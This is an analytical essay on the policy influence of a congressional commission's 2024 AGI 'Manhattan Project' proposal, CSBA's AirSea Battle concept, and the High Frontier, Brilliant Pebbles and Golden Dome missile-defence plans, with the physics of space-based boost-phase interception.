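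The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) has 32 recommendations, and the commissioners marked ten as most important. Their first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. They wanted Congress to give the executive branch money and the power to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

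The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that matched most professionals without beating the best could meet the first half of that definition but not the second. The commissioners did not say which half the programme had to satisfy before it could stop.

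Two commissioners made the case in public. Michael Kuiken, a former national security adviser to the Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, told Axios that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to be the first mover (*U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025). He mentioned the space race and the Apollo programme, and said that the government would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Jacob Helberg told Reuters that countries that exploit rapid technological change first can often shift the global balance of power.

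The argument is reasonable if the first country to build AGI gains a lasting advantage, because waiting for proof that China is trying to build it could then mean waiting too long. That reasoning supports being first whatever China does, but Helberg went further and told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI".

### What the commission knew about China

The evidence for that claim should be in the report's technology chapter, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). Its section on AI is about 26 pages long and has well over a hundred endnotes, but it does not mention AGI. The recommendation, at the front of the chapter, has no endnote.

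The section mostly compares the two countries' position in each of the things a company needs to build AI.

| | Who led, according to the commission | Evidence it cited | Signs of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | United States and partners | Chinese firms about five years behind in mass production of the best logic chips | Huawei claimed its AI chip came close to an older Nvidia one |
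| Cloud computing | United States | Three American firms had 67 per cent of the world market, three Chinese firms 8 per cent | Chinese firms expanding in Southeast Asia |
| AI models | United States | Chinese firms at least one year behind, according to industry insiders, or two, according to Alibaba's chairman | Analysts rated two Chinese models close to GPT-4 on some measures |
| Data | Neither | China had more data on its people's behaviour; American data was better and more diverse | China building state-run data markets |
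| Top 2 per cent of researchers | United States | 57 per cent worked in the United States and 12 per cent in China in 2022 | China's share was below 3 per cent in 2019 |

As evidence of China's intentions, the commission cited a 2017 government plan to lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030, and a 2024 initiative to build digital technology into the "real economy". Both are ambitious industrial plans. The military evidence was about drones, surveillance and propaganda, and the commission noted that Chinese leaders might not want to hand military decisions to a machine. It also warned that a count of 119 Chinese military AI contracts came from a few months of 2020 and was out of date.

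Think tank witnesses helped build this picture. The chapter drew on a February 2024 hearing that Helberg co-chaired. Ngor Luong of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) testified there about Chinese investment in AI (*Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission quoted Luong and two colleagues as finding that most of the Chinese state's investment funds "fail to live up to their ambitions". That finding appears deep in the chapter but not in its list of key findings.

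There was better evidence that some people in China wanted AGI. The AI company DeepSeek had said since 2023 that AGI was its goal. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for more attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The commission's section on AI mentions neither. The commissioners received classified briefings and could put material in a secret annex, so they may have known more than they published, but readers of the public report had to take Helberg's claim on trust.

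The name "Manhattan Project" implies a race against an enemy. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because scientists feared Germany would get one first. Near the end of the war, Allied investigators discovered that the German programme was years behind.

### From the commission to "Congress"

Reuters reported the proposal on the day the commission published it. Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, correctly named a congressional commission as the source and noted that the commission had given no specific investment strategies. The Washington Times (2024) also accurately called the commission a "congressionally chartered panel".

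Other outlets attributed the commission's proposal to Congress itself. The Decoder's headline, *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, is wrong, although the article underneath names a commission. A week later, Valverde (2024) made the same mistake in the headline *US Congress Eyes Manhattan-Style Project to Lead AGI Development* and in the first sentence, writing that Congress "is considering" the programme. Congress had only received the commission's annual report.

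The Decoder also left out a condition. It followed the AGI proposal with the commission's finding that the two countries were "neck and neck", with the leader depending on the technology. That finding covered AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries together. On AI models, the commission had found that the United States was ahead. Readers could easily conclude from the article that the race to AGI was a tie.

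A claim's wording can change even in a direct quotation. MeriTalk, a news site for government technology officials, quoted the commission as defining AGI as systems that would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, but the published report uses "surpass". This may have been a slip, or the reporter may have worked from an earlier version.

In its 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote that AGI "is generally defined as" systems of this kind, without citing a source. *Two Loops*, a 2026 staff paper from the commission, cites that report for the definition in its glossary. The rest of the paper describes how China uses openly available AI models across its factories and collects industrial data from them, and warns that limits on China's access to advanced chips may not stop this. That is a serious challenge to the United States, but it is quite different from a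 race to build AGI first.

By the following spring, some critics of the proposal had accepted its goal. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen and Craig Martell, a former chief digital and AI officer at the Pentagon, argued that copying the Manhattan Project would be a strategic mistake because it was too narrow a model. They preferred Apollo. But they called American leadership in AGI vital to the country's security, and the commission had led them to debate how to organise the project rather than whether to have one.

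### The commissioners' ties

While Helberg was a commissioner, he was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, the software company where Shyam Sankar is an executive. Palantir could expect to gain from a large government AI programme. Less than a month after the report came out, Donald Trump chose Helberg as under secretary of state for economic affairs, and the Senate confirmed him in October 2025. In the State Department he led Pax Silica, an effort with allied countries to secure supplies of chips and other AI materials.

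Randall Schriver, another commissioner, had been an assistant secretary of defense in Trump's first term and chaired the Project 2049 Institute, a think tank that studies Asian security. Commissions look for people with this kind of experience, so such ties are normal. Helberg's link to Palantir is more concerning because the commission's first recommendation would have sent public money to AI companies. But he had one of 12 votes, and commissioners appointed by both parties agreed with him. There is no public evidence that Palantir asked for the recommendation.

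The idea of a government AGI project was already circulating. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted one in his widely read essay *Situational Awareness*. The commission may have been responding to the same mood, but its report does not say where the idea came from.

### What Congress and the White House did

Congress did not create the programme. A month after the commission reported, a House task force led by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, published its own plan for AI. The 273-page report proposed many smaller measures and no crash programme to build AGI (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025, *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*). It is a much better guide to what members of Congress wanted at the time than the headlines about the commission.

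Congress came closest to adopting the commission's proposal in the defence law for 2026, which it passed in December 2025. The law required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study advanced AI, including AGI, and report back. The commission may have helped to make AGI a respectable subject for such a law, but Congress did not commit to the race the commission had asked for.

On November 24, 2025, a year after the commission's report, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission. The order can look like the commission's idea put into practice, because it calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

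The order's timing fits the idea that the commission influenced it, but little else does. The order tells the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data on one platform, so that researchers can train AI models for science and run experiments faster in fields such as nuclear energy and new materials. It does not set AGI as a goal or give AI equipment a DX rating. It also provides no new money, which only Congress could do. The only distinctive wording the two documents share is the name of the Manhattan Project, and nobody who drafted the order has publicly credited the commission.

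The Genesis Mission also has a clearer origin in earlier work at the Department of Energy, which the order built on. In July 2024, four months before the commission reported, the department proposed a programme to use its data and supercomputers for AI in science and security. A year later Congress gave it $150 million to prepare its scientific data and start developing AI models for science.

The Department of Energy had its own reason to talk about the Manhattan Project, because several of its laboratories began as part of that project. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright visited Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the wartime project had enriched uranium, and said the country was at the start of "Manhattan Project 2".

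## How AirSea Battle became a Pentagon concept

AirSea Battle moved far more slowly than the commission's AGI proposal, taking almost twenty years to go from war games to an official concept. The think tank most closely associated with it and the Pentagon office that later ran it both published their versions, so readers can compare them.

### From war games to an order

AirSea Battle was meant to counter what defence planners call anti-access/area denial, or A2/AD, the use of weapons and tactics to keep an opponent's forces out of a region or make them unsafe within it. Missiles that can wreck an airfield keep aircraft away, while submarines and mines threaten ships that have already arrived.

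Andrew Marshall's Office of Net Assessment began running war games about such weapons in the early and mid-1990s. In 1992 James Stavridis, then a Navy commander at the National War College, wrote a paper called *A New Air Sea Battle Concept*. This was the first known use of the term, according to a 2014 article in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute. The name echoed AirLand Battle, the 1980s plan for the Army and Air Force to hit Soviet reinforcements far behind the front before they could join the fighting.

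Krepinevich's think tank, CSBA, made the problem one of its main subjects. In 2003 Krepinevich, Barry Watts and Robert Work published *Meeting the Anti-Access and Area-Denial Challenge*. CSBA then ran several series of seminar war games, in which officers and civilian experts talked through imagined wars. According to CSBA, the games of the mid-2000s produced stark assessments of how vulnerable American bases and surface ships were in the western Pacific. Some CSBA analysts had also taken part in the Pentagon's own games.

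In July 2009 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, ordered the Navy and the Air Force to develop a concept for dealing with these weapons, and the two services formed a working group. The Pentagon made the order public in its defence review of February 2010. That month Krepinevich published *Why AirSea Battle?*, which described the threat. In May a CSBA team led by Jan van Tol proposed a response.

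The team knew the Pentagon well. Van Tol, a retired Navy captain, had twice been Marshall's military assistant, the first time from 1993 to 1996. Mark Gunzinger had advised the Air Force on the 2010 defence review and joined CSBA the month the Pentagon released it.

### CSBA's plan for a war with China

Van Tol, Gunzinger and colleagues, who wrote *AirSea Battle* (2010), did not think a war with China was likely and said they wanted to prevent one by preserving the military balance. To work out what that would take, they imagined a war ten to twenty years ahead.

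They conceded that many of the Chinese systems were "still quite rudimentary" but assumed that China would keep building at the same pace. They expected that within about a decade it would have thousands of accurate ballistic and cruise missiles, able to hit every American base in the western Pacific and threaten warships more than 1,200 nautical miles away.

The missiles would be much less useful without sensors. Airfields don't move, but to hit a ship, China would have to find it, tell it apart from merchant vessels and get its position to the missile crew in time. Van Tol and colleagues expected China to do this with satellites, drones and over-the-horizon radars, which can detect ships and aircraft at great distances. They thought these sensors were the weakest part of the Chinese system, and their plan depended on that judgment.

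In the scenario, China strikes first, with little warning. It attacks American satellites and computer networks, fires missiles at bases in Japan and on Guam, and tries to sink ships at sea. It hopes to win so quickly that the United States will decide fighting back would not be worthwhile.

The American response has two stages. The first begins with surviving the attack, as crews fly their aircraft to spare airfields and carriers stay beyond the reach of most Chinese missiles. At the same time, American forces try to blind China by attacking its satellites, radars and communications, and stealthy aircraft and submarines strike missile launchers inside China. The planners expected to destroy at most a small fraction of these, because launchers are mobile and easy to hide. They hoped to keep the launcher crews moving, so that missiles would arrive in a "drizzle" rather than a "downpour". American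 and allied forces could then win control of the air and sea, beginning around Japan.

Van Tol and colleagues used simple arithmetic to show how these measures reinforce one another. Suppose China needs ten missiles to destroy an undefended base and 20 to destroy one with interceptors. If the United States can operate from any of five bases and China can't see which one it is using, China has to fire 20 missiles at each, or 100 in all. The United States needs interceptors only at the base where its aircraft are. This advantage disappears if the blinding campaign fails, because China can then see which base to hit. The figures are invented, and an attacker with thousands of missiles could fire 100 and still have most of its arsenal left.

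In the second stage, the United States wears China down. American warships and aircraft stop merchant ships bound for China in the straits of Southeast Asia, out of range of most Chinese weapons, while factories at home replace the munitions used up in the first weeks.

The plan also assumes that Japan and Australia join the war, that neither side uses nuclear weapons, and that a long war favours the United States. Van Tol and colleagues advised planners to reconsider the concept if any of these assumptions proved wrong, but they kept all of them in place throughout their own campaign. Wohlstetter's bomber study had been more careful, because it recalculated the results for lighter and heavier Soviet attacks. Japan's support matters most, since van Tol and colleagues admitted that without it a successful defence of Taiwan or South Korea would be "problematic, at best".

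### The official version

The working group finished its concept in 2011. That August three senior officers set up an office to put it into practice, with at least two officers or civilian equivalents from each of the Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Multi-service office to advance air-sea battle concept* (2011). On November 9 three unnamed officials explained the concept to reporters, as transcribed in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Background Briefing on Air-Sea Battle by Defense Officials from the Pentagon* (2011).

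The officials told reporters that the concept was not a war plan and "isn't about a specific actor". A Bloomberg reporter remarked that they seemed to be deliberately avoiding any mention of China. One of them replied that the services only organise, train and equip forces, and that regional commanders write the plans for using them.

The concept is classified, but the Air-Sea Battle Office (2013) published a short summary of the ninth version. The summary does not mention China.

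| | CSBA's plan, May 2010 | Official summary, May 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | China | Any country or group with A2/AD weapons |
| Region | Western Pacific | Worldwide |
| Warning of attack | A few days at most | Little or none |
| Enemy sensors and communications | Blind them | "Disrupt" them |
| Enemy launchers, ships and aircraft | Suppress or sink them, with strikes inside China | "Destroy" them, location not stated |
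| Missiles already in flight | Intercept some, and make the rest less effective | "Defeat" them |
| Allies | Japan and Australia, both fighting | Partners, not named |
| Long war | Blockade and more arms production | Not covered |
| Purchases | A detailed list | None listed |

The two versions agree most on what to attack: the enemy's sensors, then its launchers, then the missiles themselves. They differ on where attacks could take place. Van Tol and colleagues assumed that neither American nor Chinese territory would be a "sanctuary", meaning a place safe from attack. The official summary warns that an enemy will strike American and allied territory, and that even the American homeland is not a sanctuary, but it does not mention American strikes on the enemy's homeland.

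Van Tol and colleagues at CSBA wanted the Pentagon to shift spending toward long-range strike weapons. By their count, it planned to spend about twenty times as much on short-range ones. They asked for a long-range aircraft that could survive over China, a stealthy drone that could fly from carriers, and a long-range anti-ship missile. They also wanted stronger buildings on Guam, restored airfields on nearby islands such as Tinian, and aircraft that could relay messages if the satellites failed.

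An official at the 2011 briefing denied that the concept was "a shopping list". The office had no power to buy anything, and its summary mostly describes training, exercises, war games and closer cooperation on budgets. The *Proceedings* article cites a February 2013 test as an example of what the office wanted. The cruiser *Lake Erie* hit a target missile using data relayed by satellite, without detecting the target on its own radar. However, the secret implementation plan describes in detail how to develop the force, so the public documents may make the two versions look more different than they are.

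The military later got some of what CSBA had asked for. The Air Force ordered a new long-range bomber, the B-21, in 2015, and has since bought a long-range anti-ship missile, but the Navy turned its plan for a carrier-based strike drone into a refuelling aircraft. This is not good evidence of CSBA's influence, because the Air Force had already been planning a new bomber until Gates halted the programme in April 2009, a year before van Tol's report.

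### How much came from CSBA

CSBA writes that its war games "shaped high-level discussions inside the Pentagon" and that its ideas influenced later Pentagon initiatives. The *Proceedings* article argues instead that there were two "increasingly disparate" concepts, which a hyphen helps to tell apart. CSBA's "AirSea Battle" was about China and, to a lesser degree, Iran. The Pentagon's "Air-Sea Battle" covered any opponent with such weapons, including those with only swarms of small boats. *Operationalizing Air-Sea Battle in the Pacific* (Ballard, Harysch and colleagues, 2015), an Air Force journal article, gives CSBA the most credit, saying that its paper "led to" the creation of the Air-Sea Battle Office.

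The dates are evidence against that last claim. Gates gave his order ten months before the May 2010 report, as Ballard and colleagues themselves record, and the office grew out of that order. But CSBA's 2003 report and its war games came early enough to have influenced Gates or his advisers.

The wording is better evidence of CSBA's influence. Van Tol and colleagues warned that A2/AD would make American operations "increasingly risky and, in some cases and contexts, prohibitively costly". Three years later the Air-Sea Battle Office called them "increasingly risky, and in some cases prohibitive". The drafters had probably read CSBA's work or something based on it. They also borrowed from *Air-Sea Battle* (2012), an article in The American Interest that presented the Air Force and Navy's position. It warned that worried allies might seek "accommodation with aggressors" or find other ways to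 defend themselves, "including weapons of mass destruction". The official summary repeats the warning almost word for word but replaces the weapons of mass destruction with "potentially destabilizing effects".

Testimony from insiders is thin and partly contradictory. CSBA names no official who used its work, but it says its 2010 report drew partly on analysis done to support the Pentagon's working group. Harry Kazianis wrote in *The Evolution of Air-Sea Battle*, published by the maritime security group CIMSEC, that CSBA developed the report without the Defense Department's support. Both accounts could be right if CSBA's analysts had already helped the working group but the Pentagon did not commission the report.

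The idea also came from inside government. Marshall's office had studied the problem first, while van Tol worked there. CSBA was more modest in 2010 than it is now, offering the report as "intellectual grist" for work the services had already begun. Gunzinger expected the official version to be "more nuanced".

The official concept was broader than CSBA's, as the *Proceedings* article says. A footnote in the CSBA report shows that the working group already had a more general concept in mind by May 2010, so officials did not invent the worldwide scope later to answer critics. But the article exaggerates the gap by treating an American invasion of mainland China as the main misunderstanding. CSBA never proposed an invasion and expected no major land operations in China.

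CSBA most likely helped persuade the services that the problem was serious, and gave them some of the words they used to describe it. There is much less evidence that it supplied the solution. It had a clearer effect on the public debate. Its report was the first detailed account that outsiders could read, so for years the Pentagon had to answer criticism of a war plan that it had not published and said it did not have. Kazianis complained that critics were still attacking CSBA's version after the official summary came out.

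### The risk of nuclear war

Critics worried most about the strikes inside China. Van Tol and colleagues wanted some of them to begin at the start of the war because the plan depended on blinding China early. The targets included radars, command networks, missile launchers and missile factories. The same branch of the Chinese military operated both nuclear and conventional missiles, so China's leaders might believe that the United States was about to destroy their nuclear weapons.

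Van Tol and colleagues mostly set aside the question of nuclear escalation. They reasoned that neither side would gain from using nuclear weapons, and noted that Germany in 1945 and Iraq in 1991 had accepted defeat without using their chemical weapons. Those comparisons are weak because neither country had weapons that could destroy its enemies' cities within hours. In a footnote, they conceded that attacks on early-warning satellites would immediately affect nuclear escalation, but treated the issue as outside the paper's scope. They did consider escalation in one case, suggesting that any new ship-launched ballistic missile should have a fairly short range so that China would be less likely to mistake it for a nuclear one.

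David Gompert and Terrence Kelly objected in *Foreign Policy* in 2013 that the concept "increases the odds that a crisis will turn violent". If each side thinks it must destroy the other's sensors first, both have a reason to attack early. CSBA had seen part of this problem and warned that moving more American aircraft to exposed bases in a crisis would increase China's incentive to strike before they could be used.

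Van Tol answered in *Defining Air-Sea Battle*, carried by the Iranian human rights news agency HRANA, that the report assumes China starts the war and that the United States never would. The aim was to ensure that Beijing never judged it a good time to start one. This is a reasonable account of deterrence, but it describes American intentions, and in a crisis Chinese leaders would have to judge American capabilities.

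The *Proceedings* article also replies that if building military strength makes war more likely, then weakness must make it less likely, which it calls "nonsensical". But Gompert and Kelly objected to a particular way of fighting, and the United States could have added strength in other ways. T. X. Hammes, a retired Marine colonel, proposed relying on a distant blockade without strikes on the mainland. Van Tol and colleagues also thought a blockade could be the most effective operation in a long war, but did not expect it to stop China from winning a short one. The choice between the two plans therefore depends on whether American and allied forces could hold out without hitting targets in China, which nobody has been able to test.

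The critics had some effect. Early official documents assumed, as CSBA's report had, that nuclear deterrence would hold. By 2014, according to the *Proceedings* article, the office's staff were considering how the concept might affect deterrence.

### The Army and the question of who decided

Gates had given his order to the Navy and the Air Force, and the Army worried about being left out. The name "AirSea Battle" added to that worry, and so did the budget, because the services were competing for less money as the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan wound down. By April 2013, supporters were defending the concept against critics inside and outside the Pentagon, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AirSea Battle's Battle* (2013).

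In Armed Forces Journal's *Air-Sea Battle*, the officers who led the AirSea Battle office said it was a misperception that the concept excluded the Army, because it was meant to let every part of the force reach the fight. Ballard and colleagues listed jobs for soldiers, including supply, security and special operations. These answers describe the concept after officials had widened it. The original office had no Army members, and it was autumn 2012 before the Army's vice chief joined the other services in signing an agreement to carry out the concept.

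In a 2013 article in the *Yale Journal of International Affairs*, "Who Authorized Preparations for War with China?", the sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued that the Pentagon had embraced AirSea Battle without a thorough review by the White House or Congress.

Officials could cite several authorisations. A civilian defence secretary ordered the work, and his successor, Leon Panetta, approved carrying it out. In January 2012 President Obama and Panetta issued strategic guidance requiring the military to be able to operate despite A2/AD weapons. According to the *Proceedings* article, using the new abilities would still require the president's approval.

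These replies show that elected leaders accepted the goal, but not that anyone outside the Pentagon compared the ways of reaching it, which was closer to Etzioni's complaint. The president can only choose among the forces that the services have built, so decisions about training and equipment made years earlier limit the options in a crisis. A House subcommittee eventually held the first open hearing on the concept in October 2013, and members asked how the office's work was entering each service's plans and budgets, according to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript.

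In January 2015 the Pentagon renamed Air-Sea Battle the Joint Concept for Access and Maneuver in the Global Commons and gave land forces a larger role in it. The new name addressed the Army's complaint by removing "air" and "sea". It also removed "battle", which the *Proceedings* article had called too antagonistic for America's relations with Asia.

### What China built

A later Pentagon estimate supported CSBA's forecast of Chinese missile numbers. Van Tol and colleagues expected China to have thousands of ballistic missiles by the 2020s. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that China had about 900 short-range, 1,300 medium-range and 500 intermediate-range missiles, as well as about 400 that could reach the United States. China had also put stealth fighters and long-range Russian air-defence missiles into service, as CSBA had predicted. In 2015 it displayed the DF-26, which can reach Guam and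 has an anti-ship version.

Like the forecasters of the missile gap, van Tol and colleagues judged a rival by its capabilities, arguing that intentions can change overnight. But China already had a large missile force in 2010 and was adding to it every year, so van Tol and colleagues were projecting a visible trend.

AirSea Battle may have encouraged the Chinese build-up, as some critics claimed, but it cannot have started it. Van Tol and colleagues traced the large increases in Chinese military spending to the Taiwan crisis of 1995 and 1996, when the United States sent two carrier groups to the area.

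It is much less certain that the weapons would work as CSBA feared. China test-fired anti-ship ballistic missiles into the South China Sea in 2020, and it now has hundreds of surveillance satellites to help find targets, but it has never fired such a missile at a defended warship in a war. The Houthi movement in Yemen became the first force to use anti-ship ballistic missiles in combat. Its missiles, much simpler than China's, hit several merchant ships in 2023 and 2024 but no American warships. This is weak evidence of how China's missiles would perform, especially if China fired many at once, but it supports van Tol's view that finding and hitting a moving ship is the hardest part of the attack.

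## What happened when missile defence claims were checked

Physicists and cost analysts can check much of the case for missile defence on paper, whereas AirSea Battle cannot be fully tested without a war. They know how fast a rocket climbs, how satellites move and roughly what the hardware costs. American presidents took up the idea of shooting down missiles from orbit in 1983 and 2025, and each time reviewers checked the claims behind it.

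### High Frontier

In the summer of 1981 Daniel Graham, a retired Army general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency, began a study called High Frontier. Its panel of ten included Edward Teller, a physicist who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, and three of Ronald Reagan's informal advisers. Another member was Edwin Feulner of the Heritage Foundation, which soon took over as the project's host.

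Graham wanted to put hundreds of satellites into orbit, each carrying dozens of small interceptors. A satellite would fire them in a cluster at a Soviet missile on its way up. Satellites with beam weapons would replace these satellites once the technology was ready. The plan also included solar power stations in orbit and a permanent space station.

*A Defense That Defends…* (Graham and Fossedal, 1983), published in the *Wall Street Journal* in April 1983, claimed that High Frontier's experts had found a way to knock out 98 per cent of a Soviet missile strike. It said America could build the system in four or five years, without lasers, for less than $5 billion. The article did not explain how the experts had arrived at 98 per cent.

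The Pentagon estimated the cost at $50 billion. Graham and Fossedal replied that this estimate assumed more than ten years of construction, and that each extra year adds over 25 per cent to the cost of a major weapon. But six extra years at 25 per cent would raise $5 billion to only about $19 billion. They also argued that hitting a missile could not be so hard, since American weapons could already hit a MiG-23 fighter "moving at the same speeds". But an intercontinental missile reaches about seven kilometres per second, while a MiG-23 flies at less than one.

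### Who persuaded Reagan

On March 23, 1983, Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The White House set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) the following January to do the research.

In *President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative Proposal 25 Years Later*, Spring (2008) wrote that the Heritage Foundation was "proud to have been there before the President's historic speech". Spring claimed only that Heritage was early there, but came closer to claiming influence by adding that SDI concentrated on space-based defences "as recommended in the High Frontier study". Graham had published that study a year before the speech, so the timing is consistent with influence.

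The panel's own papers are evidence against the claim. *High Frontier* (Koglin 2021), a student thesis based on the files of Graham and the panel's chairman, Karl Bendetsen, found that the group had split before it reached the president. Teller wanted beam weapons and threatened to leave if the report kept Graham's interceptors. Graham broke with the panel in December 1981. Bendetsen spent weeks trying to get a meeting, and learned that Reagan would not read a memo longer than a page and a half. Reagan's briefing on January 8, 1982 mentioned the interceptors but suggested that beam weapons could do everything they did. Graham then published the full study, the version that had lost, as a book endorsed by Heritage.

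High Frontier also needed the support of the armed services, but it planned to pay for the satellites partly by taking money from their existing programmes.

Koglin notes that SDI closely resembled the beam weapons in the panel's final briefing, which suggests Teller's influence rather than Graham's. Teller met Reagan in person, but White House sources said he confused the president at a meeting in September 1982, so it is hard to know how much of his advice Reagan took in.

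The evidence that the Joint Chiefs of Staff influenced Reagan's speech is stronger. Donald Baucom, the official historian of the missile defence programme, describes their meeting with Reagan on February 11, 1983. Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy, who had talked with Teller a few weeks earlier, urged the president to look again at defending the country. The chiefs told Reagan that it would be better to protect Americans than to avenge them. Six weeks later Reagan asked on television, "Wouldn't it be better to save lives than to avenge them?" The phrase is distinctive, and people who attended the meeting have described what happened there. But the chiefs had not asked Reagan to promise to make nuclear weapons obsolete, and the speech surprised much of the Pentagon.

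Reagan was also interested in missile defence before any of them advised him. Spring traces this interest to a 1979 visit to the command centre that watches for missile attacks on North America, where Reagan learned that it could track Soviet missiles but not stop them. High Frontier may have encouraged people who already agreed with him, but there is little sign that it changed his mind.

### From beams to Brilliant Pebbles

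In 1987 the American Physical Society published a review of beam weapons by a study group with access to secret research. The group found that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence. Scientists would need a decade or more of intensive research just to decide whether such weapons could work.

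The Pentagon was already turning to interceptors, which the physicists had not examined. *The Enduring Impact of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* (Bateman, 2023) reports that the first phase of the planned system would have kept interceptors in orbiting "garages". Graham had argued unsuccessfully for a similar design in 1981. Each garage would have been an easy target for an anti-satellite weapon. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers told him that such weapons and faster-burning missiles would be an affordable response to the system.

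In the late 1980s the programme's managers replaced the garages with Brilliant Pebbles, thousands of separate interceptors, each with its own sensors. The first phase called for 4,600 of them. In 1991 the Government Accountability Office put their cost at about $6.4 billion, or $1.4 million each.

Brilliant Pebbles rested on optimistic assumptions. Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026) checked them in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a report from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank in Philadelphia. In 1990 Teller and a colleague, Gregory Canavan, had allowed 600 seconds to intercept the SS-18, a large Soviet missile, before it finished releasing its warheads. Using data on a Russian space rocket built from the same missile, Lair and colleagues calculated that its engines burned for about 250 seconds. Even with time added for releasing warheads, the defenders would have had less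 than 360 seconds. Most studies also assumed an interceptor speed of six kilometres per second. A 1992 test of an interceptor designed for two kilometres per second failed.

The Pentagon ran three tests between 1990 and 1992, and Bateman reports that all were judged failures to some degree. President Clinton cut the funding in 1993. The failures made that easier, but the Soviet Union had also collapsed by then. Deployment would have broken a treaty limiting missile defences, and few in Washington wanted to abandon the treaty. It is therefore hard to say how much the technical reviews contributed to the programme's end.

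In 1995 two former SDI directors put the total spent at $30 billion, six times what Graham and Fossedal had said a working system would cost, and the United States had no interceptors in orbit. Spring argues that the money still helped to end the Cold War. Bateman, using documents from both sides, found that SDI was not a significant factor in one of Gorbachev's main concessions, his 1987 decision to negotiate on medium-range missiles without first settling the dispute over SDI.

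### The order of January 2025

On January 27, 2025, Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a missile shield for the whole United States. He called the order "The Iron Dome for America", after Israel's short-range defence system, and later renamed the project Golden Dome. The order covers attacks by major powers as well as smaller states such as North Korea, and it calls for "proliferated space-based interceptors capable of boost-phase intercept". The boost phase is the first three to five minutes of a long-range missile's flight, while its engines are burning.

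No think tank can be shown to have shaped this order. Heritage is the most likely candidate, because it has supported space interceptors since High Frontier. In 2004 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a boost-phase defence would cost between $16 billion and $78 billion. In *CBO's Cost Estimate for Boost-Phase Missile Defenses*, Spring (2004) urged Congress not to cancel the work because of that estimate. Heritage's 2023 policy manual for the next conservative president, *Mandate for Leadership*, also recommended investing in space-based missile defence.

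The order shares that theme but could have drawn it from other sources. Trump had promised an American Iron Dome during his campaign, and in 2019 his first administration had called for a study of interceptors in space. The order also mentions Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. Only the drafters could say whether they also consulted a think tank's paper.

### Why most interceptors are out of position

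Interceptors in space are attractive because a missile is easiest to hit while it is still climbing. It is bright, it is slower than it will be later, and it has not yet released its warheads or decoys. To reach it in time, an interceptor has to start from a satellite only 300 to 500 kilometres up. A satellite at that height circles the Earth about every ninety minutes, so when a missile takes off, nearly all the satellites are too far away to reach it.

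Lair and colleagues calculated how many are needed, using a method that Canavan and Teller had published in support of Brilliant Pebbles. The first step is the distance an interceptor can cover:

reach = interceptor speed × (burn time − release time) + radius of the launch area

The release time is the delay between the missile's launch and the interceptor's. The second step compares the area within reach with the band of the Earth that the satellites fly over, which gives the number of satellites needed to keep one in range. Engineers call this the absentee ratio:

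absentee ratio = 4 × (Earth's radius)² × sin(highest latitude defended) ÷ reach²

Multiplying the ratio by the number of missiles launched together gives the size of the fleet.

The Chinese missile silos near Hami lie within a circle of about 25 kilometres' radius at 42 degrees north. If the missiles burn for 190 seconds, the defenders take 30 seconds to respond, and the interceptors fly at four kilometres per second, an interceptor can travel 640 kilometres in the remaining 160 seconds. Adding the radius of the silo field gives a reach of 665 kilometres. The absentee ratio, which is the number of satellites needed in orbit to keep one within reach, is then about 248. Stopping missiles launched from all 110 silos at once would take about 27,300 satellites, or twice as many if the defenders want two shots at each missile.

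The table gives the results for three targets, with the same interceptor speed and response time.

| Target | Missiles | Time allowed for intercept after launch | Satellites | Satellites per missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean mobile missiles, fast-burning type | 4 | 100 seconds | 5,646 | 1,412 |
| Chinese silos at Hami | 110 | 190 seconds | 27,319 | 248 |
| Russian heavy missiles at Dombarovsky | 34 | 345 seconds | 2,646 | 78 |

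Lair and colleagues included the hypothetical North Korean missile in the first row to show how much burn time matters. A shorter burn reduces the interceptors' reach, and halving their reach quadruples the number of satellites needed. The attacker controls the burn time, and in 1990 the physicist Richard Garwin estimated that a missile only 5 per cent heavier could burn out in 100 seconds. The Russian figure looks low because it includes 100 seconds after the engines stop as time for interception. The missile is already releasing its warheads by then, so most of them would get through.

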